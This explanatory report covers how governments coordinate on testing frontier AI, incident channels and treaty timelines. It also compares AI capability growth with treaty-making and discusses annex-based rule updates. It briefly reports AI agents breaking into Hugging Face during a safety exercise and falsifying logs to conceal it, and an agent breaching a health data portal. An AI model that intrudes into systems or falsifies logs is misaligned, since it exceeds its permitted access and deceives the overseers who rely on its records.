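# International coordination on AI evaluation and preparedness for AI crises

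## What governments are trying to coordinate, and through which bodies

International coordination on AI evaluation and preparedness is a joint effort by governments to test the most capable AI systems, share what they learn, warn each other of serious accidents and misuse, and plan for emergencies that cross borders. The organised effort began in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of such systems at Bletchley Park in England. The meeting did not create a world AI agency, and there is still no treaty for testing models jointly. Governments instead work through separate bodies with overlapping members and very unequal powers. Some bodies run tests, others only assess tests run elsewhere, and only one has the power to fine companies.

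### Frontier AI, agents and a small test

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program itself, and "general-purpose" means that the same program can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The frontier model of one year is an ordinary model two years later. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, so they use a proxy for capability. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a model trained using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to belong to the class with the heaviest duties. Operations are easy to count but are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

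An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent can log in to a machine in another country by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster.

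An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether an agent could break into a small company's computer network. Its testers build a copy of such a network, cut it off from the internet and hide a file on one machine. They give the agent a command line and a written instruction to fetch the file, then run the exercise 20 times from the same starting point. The agent succeeds in 6 runs, or 30%.

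That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 runs. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 12% to 54%. A second institute could repeat the test exactly and count 10 successes without either institute having made a mistake. With 60 successes in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

Testers can use the same copied network for all three parts of the definition. They can order the agent to fetch the file to see what it can do. To see what it tends to do, they can give it a harmless task and watch whether it accesses unrelated machines. If it refuses the order to fetch the file, they can try to persuade it with a false story, to see what a determined user could make it do. A low score on any of these tests is weak evidence of safety, because better instructions, better tools or more time may reveal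 an ability that the first attempt missed.

Somebody then has to set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, a notification or a meeting of states. If governments had set theirs at a 50% success rate in the exercise above, 6 successes in 20 would not show whether the model had crossed it. This is one reason for joint testing, in which several governments' institutes run the same evaluation on the same model and compare results.

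Since September 2026 the US government has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry "respects the US side's wording" but still writes "artificial intelligence" itself. The US government uses its term for all AI, whether or not it exceeds human abilities, while researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean abilities beyond those of humans. Both senses can appear in the same article. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses SI for the technology in general, then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people.

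### Testing, assessing, responding, regulating

Discussions of "AI safety cooperation" tend to conflate four kinds of work, which a case from July 2026 helps to distinguish. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

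In this case, evaluation would have meant testing such agents beforehand in a closed network to find out whether they could do this and how readily they would. An evaluation covers one system at a time and produces a score with a margin of error.

Incident response begins once the break-in is under way. Responders have to work out what is happening, stop the agents and warn anyone else who may be affected, all within hours and with poor information. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, grave harm, though legal definitions differ. Early notification is a state's duty or promise to warn others quickly of an event that may affect them. Preparedness is whatever governments arrange in advance, such as plans, contacts, powers and exercises.

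Scientific assessment is slower and much broader. Experts gather published evidence, including evaluations and incident records, and judge how strong it is. For example, they might assess whether break-ins by agents are becoming more likely and how confident anyone should be about that. They don't need to run tests themselves. Finally, regulation sets out what a developer may and must do. It determines whether the company had to report the break-in, whether it could keep using the agents, and what it pays if it broke the rules.

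The skills needed for one of these tasks do not transfer easily to another. A panel of forty scientists that needs months to agree on a text cannot run a hotline. Companies may share less with a regulator that can fine them than with a testing institute they admit voluntarily, although only the regulator can require them to answer.

According to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), the UN's scientific panel is supposed to build the evidence, the UN's Global Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers, and a network of government institutes to do the evaluating. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and co-led one of the Dialogue's sessions, so this is partly a participant's hope. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes a more modest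 role for the Dialogue, as a platform where governments and others "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", which does not oblige anyone to take direction.

The testing network has narrowed its focus to measurement and evaluation. In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The release announcing this, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents measurement as the shared long-term priority and does not mention emergencies. The US-China dialogue, by contrast, covers both testing and emergencies. In a speech of 10 November 2026, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation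 and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

### What binds and what does not

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The AI example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and its parties must then implement it through their own laws. It does not cover national defence.

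States can also agree in a founding treaty to be bound by an international body's later decisions. UN members accept Security Council decisions this way under Article 25 of the UN Charter. For AI, the nearest case is the European Union, whose AI Act applies directly to companies in all 27 member states without a further national vote. No UN body has such power over AI developers. The General Assembly can set up bodies within the UN, and it created the scientific panel in August 2025 through the resolution cited on the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page. But the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations to governments, so the panel's findings are not binding even though the panel itself has a firm legal basis.

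Most of the rest consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that a state or company can drop without breaking the law. They include the Bletchley declaration and the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued in October 2023. These promises vary considerably in firmness. Bessent described one of the weakest in November 2026, an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains it.

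US-China talks show how easily such an arrangement can lapse. American and Chinese officials held a first round on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed when the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue only in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds the two-year gap remarkable given how fast the technology advanced. The new dialogue is part of the trade talks, under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It therefore involves senior people on both sides, but it also depends on how the tariff negotiation goes.

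A technical standard is a detailed document on how to do something, agreed by experts in a standards organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. EU law often does this, and a company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. Frontier AI has few settled standards. Finlay compares policymakers' position to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car.

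A state can ratify a binding treaty and then ignore it. The other parties may never find out without verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that states and companies do what they promised. A voluntary arrangement between people who trust each other can work better than an unverified treaty, and governments can set one up in weeks. Voluntary arrangements also suit the US administration, which does not want binding ones. VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Because most of the leading developers are under American jurisdiction, that position limits what any binding agreement could reach, whatever the other 192 members of the UN decide.

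### The bodies

In the last column of the table, "reports" means that a body collects or passes on information about incidents or companies' safety practices. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries.

| Body | Founded | Members | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US and the EU (as of December 2025) | None | Tests |
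| UN Panel | August 2025 | 40 experts | Findings are advisory | Assesses |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All 193 UN member states; companies, academics and civil society attend | None | None of the four; a forum for discussion |
| OECD (work on AI) | AI principles of May 2019 | 42 countries at adoption, more since | Recommendation | Assesses; reports (tracks incidents through the news) |
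| G7 Hiroshima process | May 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary code for companies | Reports (companies describe their practice through the OECD) |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission; covers 27 states | Binding, under the AI Act | Regulates; may test models; receives incident reports |
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted May 2024 | Open to states worldwide; the EU, UK and US signed in September 2024 | Treaty, binding on states that ratify once it is in force | Regulates, through national law |
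| AI summits | November 2023 | Varies with the host; 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley | Voluntary declarations | Assesses, through a scientific report commissioned at Bletchley |
| US-China dialogue | Agreed May 2026 | United States and China | Political agreement | Reports (incident channel agreed) |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and takes part in the UN bodies, but it is not a member of the International Network, which does the joint testing. Its dialogue with the United States is the only entry in the table that involves only the two leading AI powers.

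### Timeline

- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley declaration at the first AI summit.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva; South Korea hosts the second summit; the Council of Europe adopts its convention.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the EU found the International Network.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
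- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- December 2025: The International Network takes its present name.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report; the Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- September 2026: The United States and China hold the first round of their new dialogue and agree on an incident channel.
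- November to December 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on 19 November; 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the agreed date of the next AI round; The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

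## How much faster AI changes than treaties are made

In the three years since the Bletchley declaration, governments have founded several bodies to deal with frontier AI but have not agreed on a treaty for testing it. A common explanation is that AI changes within months while treaties take years. Based on rough figures for both speeds, the gap is very large for most kinds of AI work, but it is much less certain that this gap is what stops treaties from working.

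### How fast the length of AI's tasks grows

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests frontier models. In a METR paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon will fail at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may spend only minutes on each.

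METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and only 89 days for those released since 2024. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter horizon at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

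In METR's January figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. That is about a 60-fold increase in 29 months.

METR's older set of tasks is now too easy for this kind of measurement. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called values above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and says the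 latest models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Those figures are second-hand, and most of the human times behind them are estimates.

The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The re-analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time too.

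The rate of growth also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, but about 20 months for self-driving cars.

Models perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about work inside their own companies. Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also argues that OpenAI's time horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend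 would predict.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will do year-long projects, but even if progress is slower than those forecasts, AI's abilities change a good deal within seven months.

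### How long four agreements took

The relevant dates for a treaty are its mandate (when states formally decide to negotiate), its adoption (when they settle the text) and its entry into force (when it starts to bind the states that have accepted it). The table covers four agreements on nuclear and health risks, with durations counted from calendar month to calendar month.

| Agreement | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to force |
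|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | November 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 31 months | 21 months |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 4 months | 1 month |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | May 1995 | May 2005 | June 2007 | 120 months | 25 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | Not in force | 41 months | Still open |

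How long an agreement took depends heavily on the starting date. The table counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, from the UN General Assembly resolution that set out principles for the negotiation. The Assembly had already called for such an agreement in December 1961, and the treaty took 78 months counted from then. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for a revision of the health regulations in 1995, but only set up a negotiating group of governments in May 2003, after the outbreak of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease. The revision took ten years counted from the request, but two counted from the creation of the group.

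How long a treaty takes to enter into force after adoption depends largely on how many states have to ratify it. Three ratifications were enough for the nuclear accident convention, which entered into force within about a month. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by its three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union) and 40 other states. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications, and states can't sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result.

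All four negotiations in the table produced a text, so the table makes treaty-making look more reliable than it is. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and more than thirty years later there is still no such treaty.

### What 41 months of growth would mean

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. The next table applies this formula to the five months between the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 and the adoption of the nuclear accident convention, and to the 41 months the Pandemic Agreement took.

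| Doubling time | Growth in 5 months | Growth in 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months (self-driving, 2025) | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 months (METR, 2019–2025) | 1.6-fold | 58-fold |
| 4 months (readings from mid-2026) | 2.4-fold | about 1,200-fold |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 2.6-fold | about 2,700-fold |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 3.3-fold | about 16,600-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in growth over 41 months. METR's "7 months" is rounded from 196 days, and using the exact figure would give about 80-fold growth instead of 58-fold. Over five months, all the rates give modest growth, so the choice between them matters much less.

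The large growth factors are also hard to interpret. Starting from a 40-hour working week, 1,200-fold growth leads to tasks of about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. METR has no tasks of that length and could hardly time people on them. The same growth factor may also represent different gains in ability, depending on the starting task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

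Above all, the horizon measures task length, not danger. A model whose horizon has grown 60-fold is not 60 times as dangerous, since it may have become better at repairing software but no better at designing a poison. Harm can also come from very short tasks, such as sending a stolen password to the wrong person. METR's test measures what a model can do when asked, but not what it tends to do unasked, what access it has, or how good its safeguards are. All of these mattered, along with skill, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

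The tasks also favour work with checkable answers. In METR's November round, researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a problem for governments because they need new tests as AI advances faster, and AI is not yet much help in producing them.

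### Three different timing problems

The gap between the two speeds is an example of the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term in the title of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. The problem would exist even if governments knew exactly what was coming. If they were certain that AI agents would be able to run a bank's payments within two years, they would still be late if their rules took four years to make.

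David Collingridge described a different problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which change is needed. Once the effects are plain, firms and the public have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Cars spread over decades, so the dilemma does not depend on a fast technology or a slow parliament. In the banking case, change would become slow and expensive once every bank had dismissed the staff who used to process payments by hand.

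The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. If they act on weak evidence, they may ban something harmless or require a safeguard that doesn't work. Collingridge worried that waiting makes reform expensive, while the Panel worries that the harm may already have happened, which is possible even when a technology is new and nobody depends on it yet. A bank regulator would face this dilemma if two of a thousand test payments went to the wrong account and no one could say why.

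The three problems have different remedies. Faster rule-making helps with the pacing problem but does little for the evidence dilemma, because a government that can legislate in a week still has to decide whether it knows enough. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct later. For the evidence dilemma, governments can decide in advance which test result or incident will trigger action, so they don't have to argue about the standard of proof during a crisis.

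More time won't always bring governments better evidence, because companies hold much of it. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined AI's contribution to research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, especially models that Anthropic had not released. Naam points to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

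Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Treaty negotiators who relied on published results would have an out-of-date picture of the frontier and wouldn't know how out of date it was.

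### Are treaties too slow to govern AI?

The case against treaties is that AI's capabilities change faster than states can negotiate. Rules tied to particular capabilities would therefore be out of date when they took effect, so treaties would fail to govern AI.

The claim about speed holds up fairly well. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have more than doubled during even the quick negotiation after Chernobyl. Naam's figures weaken the claim for real work, and METR's figures weaken it for self-driving, but a negotiation of three or four years would still be slow compared with either. However, nobody has shown that the abilities a treaty would be about, such as helping to make a biological weapon, grow at the same rate as success on software tasks.

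A rule can be out of date by the time states adopt it. Negotiators who started in March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, might have chosen a one-hour horizon as the capability threshold for calling a meeting of states. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025. If the negotiations took 41 months, states would have adopted the threshold in August 2026, a year and a half after frontier models passed it.

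Revising a test can also change whether a model crosses a treaty's threshold. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. If a treaty had set a threshold of three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 from below it to above it without any change to the model. A treaty that relies on a test result therefore needs somebody with authority to maintain the test.

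A treaty on AI can stay relevant as the technology changes, because many duties do not depend on how capable the technology is. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and the definition of a nuclear power depends on a fixed date, 1 January 1967. The text has never changed, although weapons have changed a great deal. An AI treaty could likewise require states to report serious incidents and let a technical body set thresholds and revise them every few months. This is the best answer to the concern that treaties will become outdated, but it would require states to accept decisions in advance without having seen them. A government that refuses a strict threshold today has good reason to refuse a body that could impose one next year.

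Disasters can speed up treaty negotiations, but they evidently aren't enough on their own, and they seem to help most when a draft is ready and the duties are light. The strongest example is the convention that followed Chernobyl, and work on the health regulations also moved much faster after SARS. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the agreement that followed took 41 months and is still not in force. The drafters of the 1986 convention had an easier job for at least two reasons: the International Atomic Energy Agency already had non-binding guidelines on the subject, and the main duty was to pass on information. The pandemic negotiators had to deal with money, patents and the supply of vaccines.

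AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel in September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but they had already agreed in May to hold the dialogue, so the break-in can't be the only reason for the agreement. Relying on a disaster to start negotiations would be unwise, because it would mean waiting for the kind of clear evidence that, according to the UN Panel, may come too late.

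Conflicting interests may explain more of the delay than procedure does, and a quicker procedure would not have removed the disputes that slowed the nuclear and pandemic talks. The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the first two years of talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty disagreeing about American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies. Once they had settled that, they presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed a treaty ten months later. In the pandemic talks, rich and poor countries disagreed about who should get vaccines made from shared samples, and they adopted the main text in 2025 only by leaving the details to the annex.

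The record on AI is short but looks similar. American and Chinese officials needed no treaty, ratification or vote to keep talking after their May 2024 meeting in Geneva, yet two years passed before they agreed on a new dialogue. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" is likewise to binding rules themselves, so faster drafting would not answer it.

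This defence of treaties replaces one obstacle with another that may be harder to remove. The speed of AI development also makes the conflict of interests worse. Negotiators who began in December 2026 and took as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement would finish in May 2030. Washington and Beijing would have to judge now how much a limit on their own developers would disadvantage them by then, without a reliable forecast of what the models will be able to do or which country will be ahead.

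## How international rules can be updated without a new treaty

A treaty can set lasting duties and leave the details to annexes, which a smaller body rewrites as the technology changes. States ratify the treaty once, then accept each new version of an annex by not objecting to it. Aviation has worked this way since the 1940s, and shipping, public health and ozone protection each use a variant.

### How aviation rules change

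The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in December 1944, founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Article 37 requires ICAO to adopt international standards and to amend them "from time to time". It lists eleven subjects, such as airworthiness and pilots' licences, and also covers any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity and efficiency of flying. ICAO has used that last provision to add annexes to the convention on aircraft noise and on security against hijackers, neither of which was on the original list.

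Under Article 90, ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, first adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote (22 of 33 seats in 2000). ICAO then sends the text to every member state. The annex takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of all member states (currently 97) disapproves in the meantime.

Under Article 38, a state can depart from a standard if it finds the standard impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary. It must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has been amended, and the Council then informs all other states. For example, if ICAO requires brighter runway lights and one government can't afford them, it may keep the old lights as long as it notifies ICAO, and foreign airlines can decide whether to land there at night. An ICAO standard therefore requires a state only to comply or declare that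 it doesn't. The exception is over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

The Council can revise a safety standard in months, but changing the Convention itself takes far longer because at least two thirds of the member states have to ratify the change. In 1990, the member states voted to enlarge the Council from 33 to 36 seats. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), an official edition of the text, lists the enlargement as adopted but not yet in force, and it took effect in 2002.

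### Audits and penalties

A state can declare that it complies and then fail to supervise its airlines. Since 1999 ICAO has therefore audited governments under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The auditors check whether the state has an aviation law, a regulator with enough trained inspectors, and a working system for licensing pilots and certifying operators. ICAO publishes the results and flags the worst failings as "significant safety concerns", but it can't ground an aircraft.

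National authorities impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a country's regulator doesn't, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The European Union bans unsafe airlines from its airspace, sometimes every airline a country has licensed.

In Thailand's case, ICAO supplied the standard and much of the evidence, but the United States decided for itself how long to withhold access to its market. ICAO flagged a significant safety concern in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. ICAO removed its flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025.

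### Shipping, ozone and health

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had a slower system before it copied the principle that silence means consent. *Conventions*, an IMO guide, explains that amendments to early conventions usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. States adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. IMO had to put them into a new convention. According to the legal database i-law, states adopted it in November 1974 and it took effect in May 1980, fourteen years after the first of the amendments.

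The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, a procedure by which a rule change binds states unless they object within a set time. A change to most of the convention's technical rules fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The tonnage test lets the states with the largest fleets block a change that most parties support.

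Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can vote to cut production of a listed chemical faster, and the decision binds all of them, including those that voted against it. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, they had to stop by 1996. This power covers only chemicals already listed. Adding a new one requires an amendment that states must ratify.

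The constitution of the World Health Organization (1946) provides a quicker way to make international health rules than the ratification that the Pandemic Agreement needs. Regulations on a few subjects, including measures against the international spread of disease, bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) shortened the time for rejecting an amendment to 10 months. The earlier limit was 18 months, according to a notice in a Government of Canada publication.

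| | SOLAS (tacit acceptance) | Montreal Protocol (adjustment) | International Health Regulations (opt-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include all parties | Meeting of the parties | World Health Assembly |
| Majority | Two thirds of parties voting, with at least a third of all parties present | Consensus if possible; otherwise two thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Simple majority of those voting |
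| How a state escapes | It objects in time; enough objections stop the change for everyone | Only by leaving the protocol | It rejects the change, or accepts it with reservations, within 10 months |
| From adoption or notice to force | At least 18 months | 6 months after notice | 12 months after notice |

A Chinese guide by Shanghai Maritime University describes the SOLAS voting rule and its 18-month minimum. IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time, but i-law's list includes amendments of May 2016 that took effect 44 months later, in January 2020. That is longer than states needed to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. The ozone procedure has been quicker in practice. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records changes that the parties adopted in November 2018, which took effect on 21 June 2019.

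### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for oversight and certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Each government would continue to license and inspect its own developers, and the organization would check whether the government did so properly, much as ICAO's auditors check a civil aviation authority.

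Certified states would penalise an uncertified country by restricting trade with it. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to it. Trager and colleagues suggest that both bans could be conditions of certification, so that a state would lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified countries. Shipping offers a partial precedent, since the International Maritime Organization judges whether each country's training of seafarers meets the relevant international convention.

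The proposal leaves police powers with national governments, which makes it easier to accept than a world inspectorate. The import ban would be hard to apply, though. An aircraft shows its country of registration on its fuselage, but a customs officer can't tell which model helped to write the software in a washing machine. This kind of sanction also works best when the country it targets has more to lose than the countries imposing it. Thailand could not retaliate much against the FAA. A group of states that shut out American AI would lose access to most of the leading models, and few governments would accept that over a failed audit.

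### An AI annex revised every six months

Suppose 60 states, including the United States and China, had ratified a treaty on dangerous-capability tests. Its permanent text would require the parties to test frontier models before release, report the results to each other, and apply extra safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. An annex would specify which tests to run, how many times to run them, and where the thresholds lie.

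A technical committee drawn from governments' testing institutes would draft the annex. The International Network could supply many of the committee's members, but China does not belong to the Network, so the treaty would have to give Chinese testers seats. Developers could advise the committee but not vote.

The first version might include a simulated break-in to a small company's computer network, with 200 runs per model and a threshold of 50% success. Six months later, the leading models succeed in 190 of the 200 runs, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The committee spends January to March building a larger network and trying it on several models. On 1 April the parties adopt the new version by a two-thirds vote. They have three months to object, and it takes effect on 1 July, when work on the next version begins.

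That schedule fits Article 90 of the Chicago Convention but none of the procedures in the table. The Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice before the vote and another six months after it. Under the SOLAS minimum of 18 months, two more revisions would be pending before the first took effect. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months and 23-fold in 18.

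What would bind a state is the duty to run the current tests, report the scores and act on the thresholds. Advice on how to phrase the instructions to a model could remain a recommendation. An objecting state would have several options:

- It could gather allies. If more than a third of the parties objected, the old version would stay in force for everyone.
- It could opt out alone, keep using the previous version and publish how its tests differ, as under Article 38. The treaty could make the opt-out lapse after a year, so that the government had to defend it again.
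- It could leave the treaty.

Negotiators might also copy the tonnage test and let states with half of the world's AI computing capacity block a revision. The United States could probably then block a revision alone, and it might not join without that power.

An AI annex would raise two problems that rules on runway lights don't. First, if the committee published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and some questions about pathogens could help an attacker. The annex would therefore have to describe only the type of test and the scoring, while a few institutes kept the questions. By not objecting, governments would be accepting a text they had only partly read. Second, revising a test can make scores jump, as happened with GPT-5 in January 2026. Running the old and new tests side by side for one cycle would show how far the scores had shifted, but it would take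 extra work.

### Where the design could fail

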